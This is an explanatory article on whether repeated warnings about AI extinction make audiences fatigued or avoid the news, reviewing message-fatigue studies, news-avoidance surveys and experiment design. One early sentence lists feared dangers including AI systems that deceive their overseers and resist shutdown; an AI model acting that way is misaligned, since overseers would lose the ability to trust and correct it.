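# Do AI extinction warnings make people tune out? Apocalypse fatigue and news avoidance

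## The claim that AI warnings wear people out

An extinction warning is a public message that advanced artificial intelligence could kill all or most people. Scientists, company heads and campaigners have issued such warnings since 2023, and critics often call this doom messaging. Some of those critics, and some communicators who take the danger seriously, argue that each new warning makes the audience less willing to listen, believe or act.

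The best-known example is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published on 30 May 2023. Its signatories declare that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center wanted to make it easier for experts to voice such fears and to show how many shared them. Meta's leaders did not sign, but the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and two of the most cited living computer scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

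The sentence includes no odds, no date, no explanation of how AI would kill people and nothing for an ordinary reader to do. Later warnings include some of these details. By September 2026, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, a senior Anthropic researcher was putting the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%, and the feared dangers ranged from AI-designed biological weapons to systems that deceive their overseers and resist shutdown.

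Complaints about repetition are nearly as old as the Statement. On the day it came out, Goudarzi (2023) called it "yet another warning" in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, since more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders had signed a letter in March asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. By 2026, the complaint had become a claim that people had lost interest. According to the podcast page for the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), people simply moved on after the alarm of 2023. Robbins (2026) titled an essay *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now*. That essay appeared in September 2026, the same month as a resignation post by another Anthropic researcher that drew more than 110 million views, so at least some of the public was still paying attention.

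### The terms

Apocalypse fatigue is the hypothesis that repeated warnings of catastrophe make people lose interest or belief. The phrase had entered the climate debate by 2009, when an essay used it to explain why the public was losing interest in the subject. Researchers have measured narrower states. *Meta-Analytic Evidence That Message Fatigue is Associated With Unintended Persuasive Outcomes* (2024) defines message fatigue as the state of people who believe they have received too many similar messages and feel exhausted and bored by them. Issue fatigue is the equivalent for a running news story. Gurr and Metag (2023), in *What Leads to Audience Issue Fatigue?*, divide it into three parts: less willingness to take in information about the issue, annoyance and anger at the issue, and a sense of having more information than one can process.

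Compassion fatigue is reduced concern for suffering after repeated exposure to it. The term first described nurses and carers, and researchers later applied it to news audiences.

News avoidance means deliberately limiting one's exposure to news, sometimes or often. The Reuters Institute at Oxford tracks it across dozens of countries. In *News Avoidance and Fatigue*, Zamith distinguishes this from unintentional avoidance, where a person just prefers other media, such as someone who misses the bulletin because they watch football every evening.

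Disengagement means paying less attention to an issue, or doing less about it, than before. A person who never cared about AI therefore can't disengage from it.

### A chain of four steps

Put together, the claim runs as follows.

1. The same people meet extinction warnings again and again.
2. The repetition leaves them exhausted, full of dread or bored.
3. Because of that feeling they avoid the next warning, or they hear it and give it less weight.
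4. They end up less engaged with the danger than they were at the start.

All four have to hold for the warnings to be wearing people out, and any of them can fail while the others stand.

People who follow AI for a living may have seen hundreds of warnings since 2023, but the general public may have seen far fewer. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the Statement and the 2023 summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. This doesn't prove that few people heard the warnings, but it suggests that few were curious enough to look further. Axios describes the alarm of September 2026 as the moment when millions discovered that AI researchers routinely argue over the odds of extinction. If so, those people could not already have been tired of hearing about it.

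More exposure to a topic doesn't reliably make people tired of it, either. Gurr and Metag surveyed 636 Swiss news users three times in the spring of 2019, when Brexit was heavily covered, and matched their answers to the content of 1,275 Brexit reports in 36 outlets. The number of reports a person was likely to have seen had no significant effect on their fatigue. Repeated information, complexity and a focus on political tactics did affect fatigue, but only weakly. One standard deviation more repetition (roughly, the typical spread between respondents) raised fatigue by 0.04 of a standard deviation. Negative tone and sensationalism made no difference. The researchers point out that Brexit had been running for three years by then, and people who were already sick of it may have cut down on their reading, which would hide an effect of exposure on fatigue.

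Other work points the same way, over short periods. *On the Impact of Chronic Message Fatigue on Informational and Behavioral Outcomes* (2026) surveyed Americans about vaccine messages in two waves, with 601 people in the first and 305 in the second. Those who had seen more messages at the first wave were less fatigued at the second, although within the second wave heavier exposure went with more fatigue. In the experiments of *Fanning the flames or burning out?* (2023), people read threatening messages about climate change day after day. Fear did not fade over three days. Over seven days it rose and then levelled off at about the sixth message, while salience (how high people rank an issue among those that matter to them) and personal efficacy (the belief that one can do something useful about it) rose steadily. A week is much shorter than three years of headlines, but these results seem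 hard to reconcile with a theory that every extra warning weakens people's response.

The feelings in the second step also differ more than the word "fatigue" suggests. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026), a study of online posts, includes a young person whose anxiety grew after reading expert commentary on extinction, to the point of panic, fear for family members and exhaustion. The warnings still affected this person strongly. A bored reader is in nearly the opposite state, closer to desensitisation, which is a weaker emotional response to the same thing after repeated exposure. Either reader may stop reading, but a communicator who mistakes distress for boredom and makes the warnings more alarming will frighten the anxious reader further.

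There is better, though limited, evidence that fatigue leads people to avoid the news. *Examining Avoidance of Ongoing Political Issues in the News* (Gurr and Metag, 2021) used the same Swiss panel to compare each person with themselves over time. When someone's fatigue with Brexit rose, they skipped more reports on it and paid less attention to the ones they had started. Rising fatigue did not lead people to avoid discussing Brexit with friends or family.

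People who are tired of a message also tend to give it less weight, but the relationship is modest. *Meta-Analytic Evidence That Message Fatigue is Associated With Unintended Persuasive Outcomes* pools 18 studies with 24,236 participants and finds a correlation of −0.25 between fatigue and the outcomes the messages were meant to produce. This accounts for about 6% of the variation between people. The size of the correlation differed a good deal from study to study, for reasons the researchers mostly could not identify. The correlation also doesn't show that fatigue causes the weaker response, since people who never liked the advice may be quick to report that they are tired of hearing it.

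Even people who avoid news about a subject do not necessarily disengage from it. Suppose a nurse has read four long articles on AI extinction and skips the fifth. She may have stopped caring, or she may have made up her mind, written to her member of parliament and have no need for another article. The Swiss respondents who skipped the Brexit reports but kept talking about Brexit did not fully fit either description.

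In one popular version of the claim, repeated warnings make people distrustful rather than tired. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for the British campaign Pull the Plug, argues that technology executives have raised many alarms, that the disasters have not arrived, and that the public now wonders whether each new catastrophe is real or a prelude to a share offering. Pausing the warnings would do little to win back people who suspect a sales pitch, though it might help those who are only tired. Jones does not measure the lost trust, and the essay's only opinion figure, 89% public support for regulating AI, does not suggest that the public has given up on the subject.

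### Four states that look like fatigue

Trippenbach and colleagues, most of whom work for organisations that try to shape public debate on technology, observe that three years of prominent extinction warnings have produced no mass movement. They argue that people avoid reminders of death, have a poor feel for exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. These reasons have little to do with fatigue, since they would apply as much to the first warning a person hears as to the fiftieth.

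On Gurr and Metag's account, fatigue develops only after a period of exposure. It can affect people on either side of an issue, and it affects those who were interested enough to follow the news in the first place. The typical fatigued person therefore used to pay attention. At least four other kinds of people are just as quiet, so it is useful to ask what came before the silence.

Some people have never heard the warning that AI could cause human extinction. If a pollster asks one of them whether she worries about it, she may say "not much" because the idea is new to her and she has little time to think before the next question. On a chart, her answer looks the same as that of someone who was alarmed in 2023 and has since lost interest.

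Others have heard the warning and don't believe it. Owen hears the argument for the first time when a scientist says on the radio that AI could kill everyone. He thinks of *The Terminator* and laughs. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, expects most people to dismiss the idea at once, partly because of normalcy bias, the habit of assuming that things will carry on as they always have. Owen could come to resemble the suspicious public that Jones describes if he heard twenty more such interviews, but repetition can't explain why he laughed the first time.

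Other people believe the warning and feel powerless. Leila, a school librarian, has read two books on the subject and found them convincing. She changes the channel when it comes up because she cannot think of anything a school librarian could do about it. She lacks a sense of efficacy. This state is the easiest to mistake for fatigue, since she avoids the news on purpose and it makes her miserable, and powerlessness and fatigue can make each other worse. But fatigue takes repeated warnings, while a single warning that gave her nothing to do could have left Leila feeling powerless.

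The last group believes the warning but cares more about something else. Someone in this group might think a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe sounds about right, yet name housing as the country's most important problem because his rent has gone up. Polls suggest that many people are in this position. Trippenbach and colleagues report that around 60% of people in various surveys express concern about losing control of AI. But when the Seismic Foundation, where two of them work, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025, respondents placed AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Despite its title, Robbins's essay also provides evidence of low salience, because it reports that AI had not featured in British polls that let people name their own concerns. This would be evidence of boredom only if people had once been concerned about AI and then lost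 interest.

### What depends on the answer

The best way to get the warnings heard depends on why people ignore them, and the remedies conflict. If audiences are fatigued, the next warning should wait, or at least contain something new. But Marta needs more warnings, Owen needs evidence or a speaker he trusts, Leila needs something to do, and Tom needs a reason to connect AI with the things he already worries about. A campaigner who goes quiet to spare a tired public will never reach Marta. The harm from warning a tired public too often, however, might only appear later. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, fears a boy-who-cried-wolf situation, in which the public has stopped listening by the time artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) arrives.

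Critics who think the warnings harmful or mistaken have just as much at stake in whether people tune out, though their complaints do not all fit together. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objects that talk of apocalypse draws attention from damage AI is already doing. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that frightening stories win large audiences, which encourages more of them. *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause*, an opinion piece in Capital Brief, describes AI executives as baffled that the public took their dark predictions at face value. All three objections assume that people are listening. If apocalypse fatigue is real, mistaken alarm will fade on its own, and these critics can worry less about panic and more about people ignoring real dangers too. Jones, who thinks the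 danger of AI-built bioweapons is serious, fears that constant hyperbole is already making people less receptive to warnings about it.

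## How to tell whether an audience is fatigued

Fatigue is a change in people who used to pay attention, so a single survey can't establish it. A researcher has to compare the same people before and after the warnings, or compare people who heard the warnings with similar people who didn't. She also has to decide what kind of change to look for, because an audience can respond less in at least six ways.

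| What may change | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Attention | Time spent on a warning, and what readers remember of it |
| Emotion | Ratings of fear, dread, boredom and annoyance straight after reading |
| Belief | The odds people give to human extinction from AI |
| Salience | The issues people name, unprompted, as most important |
| Avoidance | Warnings left unopened, or answers to a question like the Reuters Institute's about avoiding news |
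| Action | Letters sent, money given, meetings attended |

A change in one of these does not imply a change in the others. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* tested ten strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six shifted several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, but none increased donations to environmental causes. A campaign that measured only donations would have dropped those six strategies despite their effect on attitudes.

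Gurr, Schumann and Metag (2022) argue in *Negative effects of long-lasting media attention to public issues on recipients* that people may still think an issue is important but lose the motivation to read about it because the reports have become repetitive. A rise in efficacy can also be misleading. *Fanning the flames or burning out?* found such a rise during a week of climate messages. Chris Skurka, who worked on the study, suggests in Penn State's *Doom-and-gloom climate news may scare but also encourage audiences* that frightened people may convince themselves they have some control. If so, part of the rise was a way of coping with fear and doesn't show readiness to act.

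A drop in fear would not prove that AI warnings had made people disengage. Someone who was terrified in 2023 and feels calm now may be spending her weekends collecting signatures for a petition.

### The message fatigue scale

The usual questionnaire is the message fatigue scale, which So, Kim and Cohen published in 2017 for research on health campaigns. People rate their agreement with each of its 17 statements from 1 to 7. *Examining the Relationship Between Message Repetition, Message Fatigue, Psychological Reactance* (Thomas, 2023) describes the scale's four parts and adapts the statements to messages about breast cancer and HPV, a virus that can cause cervical cancer. The sample statements below replace those topics with AI extinction.

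| Part | What it means | Sample statement, reworded for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Overexposure | Having met the message more often than one wanted | I've heard about AI wiping us out more than I ever needed to. |
| Redundancy | Finding that the messages repeat one another | Warnings about AI extinction are all starting to sound alike. |
| Exhaustion | Being worn out by them | I am sick of hearing that AI could kill everyone. |
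| Tedium | Being bored by them | I find warnings about AI extinction dull. |

Kim and Cohen tested the scale on 412 people for safe-sex messages and on 396 for anti-obesity messages. People with higher fatigue scores were more annoyed by the messages and more inclined to avoid them. In the anti-obesity study, they also paid less attention to a message on the subject, thought about it less and argued against it more.

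Researchers disagree about whether to add the four parts together. Kim and Cohen found that the parts correlated closely enough to form a single score, and *Revisiting the Psychometric Properties of the Message Fatigue Scale* (2025) reached the same conclusion from a two-wave survey about vaccines. But Skurka and Keating (2024), in *How repeated exposure to persuasive messaging shapes message responses over time*, say that researchers need to keep two dimensions of fatigue separate. Some studies use only one part. *The Relationship between Future Anxiety Due to COVID-19 and Vigilance* used only the four exhaustion statements, so its average of 4.2 out of 7 isn't comparable with a score on all 17.

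For AI warnings, it seems safer to report the parts separately. A policy analyst who reads about AI all day could truthfully agree that she has lost track of how many warnings she has seen and can predict what the next one will contain. She would score high on overexposure and redundancy without being tired or bored.

Message fatigue also differs from information overload, which So, Kim and Cohen attribute to many varied or contradictory messages. Someone who hears one scientist put the odds of extinction at 10% and another call the idea nonsense may give up because they can't tell whom to believe. They need help comparing the arguments, and a fresher warning would only add to the overload.

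Questionnaires about single news issues mix the two. The nine statements about Brexit that Gurr and Metag used cover all three parts of issue fatigue, including overload. Gurr and colleagues count someone as fatigued only if they have at least a little of each, so a person who is furious about Brexit but reads all the coverage isn't fatigued.

The Swiss Brexit panel also shows that a single score can't tell you whether fatigue has risen. Average fatigue was 2.78 on a five-point scale in the first survey, in April 2019, then 2.76 in May and 2.77 in the last survey, which ended in June. A person's score in one survey strongly predicted their score in the next. A pollster who asked only in June would have found many fatigued people and might have blamed the spring's news, although the average had not risen since April.

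### Arguing back and switching off

Fatigue could make a warning fail through inattention or through reactance, which is resistance to a message that feels like pressure or manipulation. In 2018, Kim and So compared the two in 312 overweight or obese American adults. They measured how tired participants already were of anti-obesity messages, gave them a message recommending four weight-control habits, and asked whether they intended to adopt them. Inattention helped explain the link between fatigue and weaker intentions for all four habits, while reactance helped explain it for only one. Because the researchers did not induce fatigue, a prior dislike of the advice could also explain part of the link.

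The balance may be different for other subjects. *Understanding unsustainable action*, a doctoral dissertation from Utrecht University, found that fatigue with climate messages lowered people's engagement by increasing their reactance. Making climate change look more or less threatening in the messages had no effect.

Reactance is much easier to see than inattention. Thomas describes how people who feel pushed may do the opposite of what a message recommends, deny the threat or attack the source. A reader who resents yet another AI warning might reply that the scientists are only after funding, which would look just like the distrust Jones describes. An inattentive reader scrolls to the end, remembers nothing and doesn't reply. A campaign that judges its audience by the replies it gets will therefore overestimate reactance.

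### A test of repeated warnings

A randomised experiment could show whether repeated warnings cause fatigue. It might run as follows.

1. Recruit people who agree to receive a weekly email. Before the first one, ask how likely they think extinction from AI is, which issues matter most to them, what they have done about AI and how tired they are of hearing about it.
2. Assign them at random to four groups, and send everyone six emails over six weeks. One group gets six extinction warnings. Another gets three warnings and three emails about, say, sleep. Another gets one warning and five emails about sleep. The control group gets six emails about sleep.
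3. Write a new text for each warning, and send the last one in the same week to all three groups that receive any.
4. Two weeks later, offer everyone the same further warning. Record who opens it, how long they stay and whether they use a link to write to their representative.
5. Repeat the opening questions with everyone, including those who ignored the offer, and add the message fatigue scale and questions about reactance.
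6. Compare the groups as the draw made them, and keep in the count anyone who stopped reading in the second week.

The emails about sleep serve as a control, because people can tire of email or of being studied, whatever the subject. Thomas sent 179 women the same health text on four consecutive days and found that fatigue rose with repetition. But every woman got all four texts and filled in a survey after each, so it is hard to tell whether the subject or the routine tired them. Skurka and Keating included control messages when they showed people advertisements against distracted driving over nearly two weeks. The driving advertisements produced more reactance and more thought than the control messages, but no more fatigue. Anger grew with each exposure, so a study that measured only fatigue would have missed the irritation.

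In the AI test, the six-warning group would show apocalypse fatigue if it opened the final offer less often than the one-warning group and was more exhausted or bored. If it opened the offer less often but was no more tired and had written more letters, its members would be more like the nurse who skips the fifth article because she has already made up her mind. If all four groups ignored the offer, including the control group, the most likely explanation is that few of their members cared about the subject in the first place.

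Averages can also hide opposite effects in different groups. In *Two faces of message repetition*, So and Song exposed 845 people to five messages about limiting climate change. Repetition reduced fatigue and made the messages more persuasive among people who already favoured what they advocated, but had the opposite effects among those who didn't. An AI study with equal numbers of supporters and sceptics could therefore find no average effect even though the sceptics were becoming more fatigued. Researchers can use the opening questionnaire to analyse the two groups separately.

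### How many people it takes

The size of the study depends on the smallest effect worth finding. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, meaning the study would detect a real effect of that size four times out of five. They usually combine this with a two-sided 5% test, which would wrongly report a difference in either direction one time in twenty if none existed.

For a difference between two averages, such as fatigue scores, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

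n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.842)² ÷ d²

Here d is the standardised difference, which is the gap between the averages divided by the standard deviation. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.842 from 80% power. Detecting a standardised difference of 0.2, which researchers usually call small, requires about 393 people per group.

Opening rates need more. If 30% of the one-warning group open the final offer and 25% of the six-warning group do, the formula becomes

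n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.75) ÷ (0.30 − 0.25)²

which gives about 1,250 per group, or 5,000 people for all four. These figures cover one planned comparison. A researcher who wants to compare every pair of groups, or supporters and sceptics separately, needs more.

Most studies don't have the budget to detect very small effects. Detecting a standardised difference of 0.04, the size of the link between repetition and fatigue in the Swiss panel, would require about 9,800 people per group.

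People also drop out of repeated surveys. Thomas enrolled 636 women, and 179 took part in at least four of the five surveys. At that rate, a researcher would have to start with about 1,400 people per group to finish with 393. Even then, the result could mislead, because the people most tired of the messages may be the first to leave. The record of who opened the final email avoids this problem because unopened emails also count as data.

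### Who opens the fifth message

Most evidence on warnings does not come from experiments like this. A campaign typically surveys the people who still read its emails, which leaves out anyone who has stopped reading them.

Suppose a campaign emails 1,000 people, of whom 400 are concerned about AI and 600 are not. If 90% of the concerned people and 40% of the unconcerned people open the fifth message, 360 of the 600 openers are concerned. That is 60%, compared with 40% of the full list, so the campaign could easily announce that five messages had raised concern by 20 points, although nobody had changed their mind. Comparing openers with non-openers would be even more misleading. Only 40 of the 400 non-openers, or 10%, are concerned, so the messages would appear to have raised concern by 50 points.

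The same sorting can hide real fatigue. Suppose another 200 of the unconcerned people tire of the messages by the tenth one and stop opening them. That leaves 360 concerned readers and 40 unconcerned ones. The audience looks more committed because 90% of it is now concerned, even though the campaign has lost a third of its readers.

Academic research on message fatigue has a similar weakness. *No more messages*, a 2025 review of 35 studies of fatigue with health messages, counted 16 surveys and only seven experiments. In a survey, the people who see the most messages may differ from others in ways that bias the result in either direction. Li and Shen (2026), in *On the Impact of Chronic Message Fatigue on Informational and Behavioral Outcomes*, found that people who said in a first survey that they intended to look for vaccine information were less tired of vaccine messages in a second. Such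 people probably see more messages than most, which would make exposure look harmless. But according to research that Thomas cites, tobacco users report more fatigue with anti-tobacco messages than non-users who have seen the same number. Since campaigns aim at tobacco users, exposure could look more tiring than it is.

### Asking readers whether they changed

A common shortcut is to show people a warning and ask whether it made them more concerned. Wilson did this in a pilot study with 100 Americans, reported in *Effective AI Outreach*. Each participant read one of four short texts: a summary of experts' fears, an explanation of how AI systems can pursue goals too literally, an analogy with an eight-year-old who must hire someone to run a trillion-dollar company, or a story in which people gradually lose control of AI. Reading the text and answering the questions took three minutes on average.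 Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. Wilson concludes that public views of AI risk are highly open to influence.

The figures are weaker evidence than they look. Wilson did not ask participants how concerned they were before they read the text, so they had to estimate how much their concern had changed. Someone who was already very worried and liked the text might tick "much more concerned" simply to show agreement. The answer options were also unbalanced, with three degrees of "more" and one of "less". This made "slightly more concerned" the middle option, which people with no strong view might well choose, and 27% chose it. Twenty of the 100 participants were Wilson's friends and family, who presumably knew what Wilson hoped to find. There was also no comparison group that read about something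 else, which would have shown how many people report a change after reading anything.

The comparison between the four texts is even less reliable. The story about losing control had the largest average shift, 1.88 on a scale from −1 to 3, compared with 1.24 for the text about literal goals. But only 25 people read each text. With groups that small, a study has 80% power only for a standardised difference of about 0.8 or more, four times the size in the example above. Wilson acknowledges that the differences between the texts could be due to chance.

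Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) used a stronger design in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They asked people for their views on AI, such as whether humans could lose control of it, before and after reading. Of the 815 Americans in the analysis, 97 read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic dangers, and the rest read neutral explanations of chatbots or recommendation systems. The alarming articles changed readers' views substantially, which is good evidence that a warning can shift opinion, at least briefly. The result is weaker evidence of how people treat warnings at home, because the researchers paid participants, tested them on each article and excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of nine answers right. The study was therefore unlikely to detect inattention, which mattered most in Kim and So's study.

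Neither of these AI experiments tested repetition, since each measured the effect of a single reading session. The closest precedent for the six-week test concerns climate change. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* followed 2,588 people through five surveys. Some saw one persuasive message and others saw three, two days or a week apart. Three messages persuaded people no more strongly than one, but a week later 83% of the effect remained, compared with 32% after a single message. The study found no sign of a backlash. After eight weeks the advantage had gone, and only 6 to 8% of people were still persuaded. If the effect of AI warnings fades as fast, a fall in concern between two polls a few months apart could mean that people have forgotten the warnings and need another, rather than that they are fatigued and need fewer.

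## How many people already avoid the news, and why

Many people deliberately limit how much news they see, whatever the subject, so a warning about AI may never reach them if it comes as news. The Reuters Institute asks people every year, "Do you find yourself actively trying to avoid news these days?" Its *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) reports that 42% of 97,520 people in 48 markets (mostly countries) answered "sometimes" or "often", up from 29% in 2017, when the Institute first asked.

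The Reuters Institute's *Understanding young news audiences at a time of rapid change* reports that, in countries that were in every year's survey, avoidance rose by 12 points between 2017 and 2025 both among people aged 18 to 24 (from 30% to 42%) and among people aged 55 and over (from 25% to 37%). Some of the overall increase could still come from adding countries where avoidance is common, because the Institute surveyed fewer countries in 2017.

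AI warnings can't explain most of this rise. Avoidance had already reached 38% in the Institute's 2022 report, the year before the *Statement on AI Risk* came out.

The Institute describes avoidance as flat over the last year, although it had reported 40% (Reuters Institute, 2025). Chance would rarely move the result by even half a point in random samples of almost 100,000 people, but these samples aren't random, and a small change in who took part could account for the difference.

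News avoidance varies widely between countries. *What do Greece, Bulgaria, Croatia, and Turkey have in common?*, an article on the Turkish journalism site Journo, puts it at 63% in Croatia and 60% in Greece, Bulgaria and Turkey. In 2025, it was also at least 60% in all four, compared with 21% in Taiwan and 11% in Japan. People in all six places could read about the same wars and AI warnings, so much of the gap probably comes from local politics and media. Maja Sever, who leads the Croatian journalists' union, blames fatigue, distrust and powerlessness. Can Ertuna, a Turkish academic, thinks people who see no point in taking part in politics also see no point in watching the news.

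The largest changes in 2026 were in countries where avoidance had been low, with rises of 9 points in Norway and 7 in Denmark. The Institute's researchers suggest that one cause was the crisis over Greenland, a Danish territory, which escalated in January, during the survey. They also point to Norwegian media's extensive coverage of two scandals involving Crown Princess Mette-Marit. The researchers infer these causes from the timing and did not test them. If they are right, a few heavily covered stories can increase avoidance within weeks, and some of the people who began avoiding the news may have returned to it by the summer.

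Interest in news has fallen more steadily. In 46 markets with comparable data, the share of people who are very or extremely interested dropped from 59% in 2021 to just under 46% in 2026. Over the same period, the share who have little interest in news and follow it about once a week at most rose from 16% to 25%. Jim Egan, the lead author of the 2026 report, gives two reasons on the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026). One is that news has to compete with everything else on a phone, which has little to do with apocalypse fatigue. The more relevant one is that some people have responded to events with anxiety and disillusionment.

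### What the survey can miss

YouGov, a polling company, runs the survey online, so people without internet access can't take part. This matters most in poorer countries. The 2025 report warns that its Nigerian and Kenyan samples consist of English speakers with more education.

Online pollsters normally recruit set numbers of people of each age, sex and region so that the sample resembles the population. These quotas don't correct for other differences between people who agree to answer surveys and people who don't. Ejaz, Mukherjee and Fletcher (2025) warn in *Climate Change News Audience Report 2025* that online samples tend to include too many politically engaged people. People with no interest in public affairs may ignore both the news and surveys, so an online survey could undercount the people who are hardest to reach with news.

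The answers also depend on what people mean by "avoid". The Institute's researchers describe avoidance as an attitude as much as a behaviour, because it includes people who want to cut down on news but haven't managed to. A woman who deletes her news app on Monday and reinstalls it on Wednesday could truthfully answer "often", and the survey doesn't measure how much news she reads.

The result also depends a good deal on the cut-off. In the 2024 survey, according to Press Gazette, only 25% of British respondents said they never avoid the news. A campaigner could therefore claim that about three quarters of the British public avoid the news at least occasionally.

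### Selective and consistent avoiders

*Conceptualizing News Avoidance* (Skovsgaard and Andersen, 2020) traces deliberate avoidance to three complaints: the news is too negative, it can't be trusted, and there is too much of it.

Deliberate avoiders also differ in how much they avoid. The Institute's researchers describe selective avoiders as people who struggle with the amount of news and protect themselves from it at certain times or on certain topics. Consistent avoiders follow hardly any news, and they tend to have little interest in it and less education. Toff, Palmer and Nielsen (2023) interviewed consistent avoiders in Britain, Spain and the United States for their book *Avoiding the News*. They found that these avoiders are more likely to be young, female and working class. Many had no friends or relatives who followed the news, and saw it as something for other kinds of people.

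The Institute's question combines both groups in one figure. Nic Newman, the 2025 report's lead author, stresses on the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2025) that many people avoid news only at certain times of day or on certain stories. He calls this "a perfectly reasonable reaction" to news that arrives around the clock.

The difference matters a lot to someone planning a warning. Priya turns off her notifications at eight in the evening because she sleeps badly after reading about war, but she may well read about AI over breakfast. Dean hasn't followed the news since he left school, and will hear about AI extinction only if his brother mentions it or a clip turns up between football videos. Priya could eventually tire of AI warnings, but Dean has heard hardly any, so he is in much the same position as Marta, who had never heard that AI could cause extinction.

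In Britain, 52% of women and 41% of men avoided the news sometimes or often in 2024. In 2025, people aged 18 to 24 were no more likely to avoid news than other people under 55.

### The reasons people give

News avoiders in the 2025 survey could give more than one reason. *News trends for 2025* (Tobitt, 2025) reports the share of avoiders who gave each reason, shown in the middle column below. The last column is that share multiplied by 40%, the share of all respondents who avoided news that year.

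| Reason | Share of avoiders | Approximate share of all respondents |
|---|---|---|
| News has a bad effect on my mood | 39% | 16% |
| I am worn out by the amount of news | 31% | 12% |
| There is too much coverage of war and conflict | 30% | 12% |
| I am fed up with news about politics | 29% | 12% |

Feeling worn out is the reason for avoiding the news that is closest to fatigue, and only about one person in eight both avoided the news and gave that reason. In 2024, when the Institute asked everyone, not just avoiders, 39% felt worn out by the amount of news, up from 28% in 2019, according to Press Gazette. This included 43% of women and 34% of men. The gap suggests that many people who feel worn out still follow the news, although the two surveys were a year apart and worded the question differently.

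The most common reason for avoiding the news is its effect on mood. This need not conflict with the Swiss research on Brexit, in which negative tone had no effect on people's fatigue, because news can spoil someone's mood without tiring them. If a report about a massacre ruins someone's evening, they may switch off the next bulletin to avoid another bad evening, even if they have seen little news that month. An extinction warning could put people off in the same way the first time they hear it, in which case sending fewer warnings would not solve the problem.

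Powerlessness matters more to younger people, who are more likely than older people to say they feel unable to do anything about threats such as climate change and economic insecurity. A 22-year-old British woman told the Institute's researchers that political news "makes me feel small" and that there was no point in listening because her views would change nothing. Leila, the librarian who believes the AI warnings and changes the channel, is in the same position.

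Young people who avoid the news are also more likely than older avoiders to say it is irrelevant or confusing. Among avoiders aged 18 to 24, 21% gave irrelevance as a reason and 15% said news was hard to understand, compared with 16% and 5% of those aged 55 and over. Readers could have the same complaints about a warning that assumes they already know how companies train AI systems.

The percentages are a reasonable guide to how avoiders explain themselves, but they are less useful for predicting what would bring them back. People don't always know why they avoid the news, and picking a reason from a list is easier than remembering what they were thinking when they closed the app. Some may also say the news is bad for their mood because that is more comfortable than saying they don't care.

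### Why gloomy headlines still attract clicks

The best experimental evidence seems to indicate that bad news attracts readers rather than driving them away. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 22,743 randomised experiments that Upworthy, an American website, had run on its own visitors. For each story, Upworthy wrote several headlines, showed them to different visitors at random and counted the clicks. The experiments covered about 105,000 versions of stories, which visitors saw more than 370 million times and clicked on about 5.7 million times.

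The researchers counted the positive and negative words in each headline. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, while positive words lowered it. Upworthy randomly assigned readers different headlines for the same story, so differences between readers or stories can't easily explain the result.

The effect is small in absolute terms. Visitors clicked about 1.54% of the time, and one more negative word raises that by 2.3%, to about 1.58%. That is about 35 extra clicks for every 100,000 times a headline is shown.

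Robertson and colleagues measured which headlines people click once they are on a news site, while the Reuters Institute asks whether people try to stay away from news altogether. Both findings can be true of the same person. Someone who clicks on a headline about a disaster may feel miserable afterwards and decide to stay off the site for a week.

They can also be true of different people. In that case, an editor who relies on headline tests may not notice that readers are leaving, because the tests don't include people who have stopped visiting. Suppose that the gloomier headline gets more clicks in every test, but a gloomy front page gradually drives away 3% of visitors. The site now shows the headline 97,000 times instead of 100,000 and gets about 1,528 clicks, 12 fewer than before.

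CSIS could therefore be right that frightening AI stories win large audiences, even though many people avoid the news. But Upworthy ran these tests between 2013 and 2015 on stories about many subjects, and a negative word in a headline about school lunches is much milder than a claim that everyone may die.

### Avoiding news about one threat

Climate change is the closest comparison, because scientists have warned the public about it for decades and the Reuters Institute has asked people separately about avoiding climate news. *How we follow climate change*, the institute's 2022 survey of eight countries, found that people avoided climate news almost as widely as news in general. If years of alarm had made people especially keen to avoid the subject, avoidance should have been higher for climate news than for all news. The comparison isn't perfect, since someone who avoids all news will probably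 also report avoiding climate news.

A year later, the Reuters Institute (2023) found that use of climate news had risen slightly in most of the eight countries, but avoidance was roughly stable, with slight falls in Britain, the United States and Pakistan.

Ejaz and colleagues found that the share of people who had seen, read or heard any climate news in the previous week fell from 55% in 2023 to 47% in 2025. Since 2022, the share has fallen by 7 points in Britain, 11 in the United States and 15 in France, but has held steady in Brazil, India and Pakistan.

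A reduced supply of climate news could explain this decline at least as well as fatigue. Use fell among people over 45 and for television news, but held up among younger people and for other sources. Interest in climate news stayed high in most countries. Ejaz and colleagues conclude that part of the decline comes from reduced supply, especially on television. When a broadcaster drops its climate reports, its viewers see less climate news even if they aren't avoiding it.

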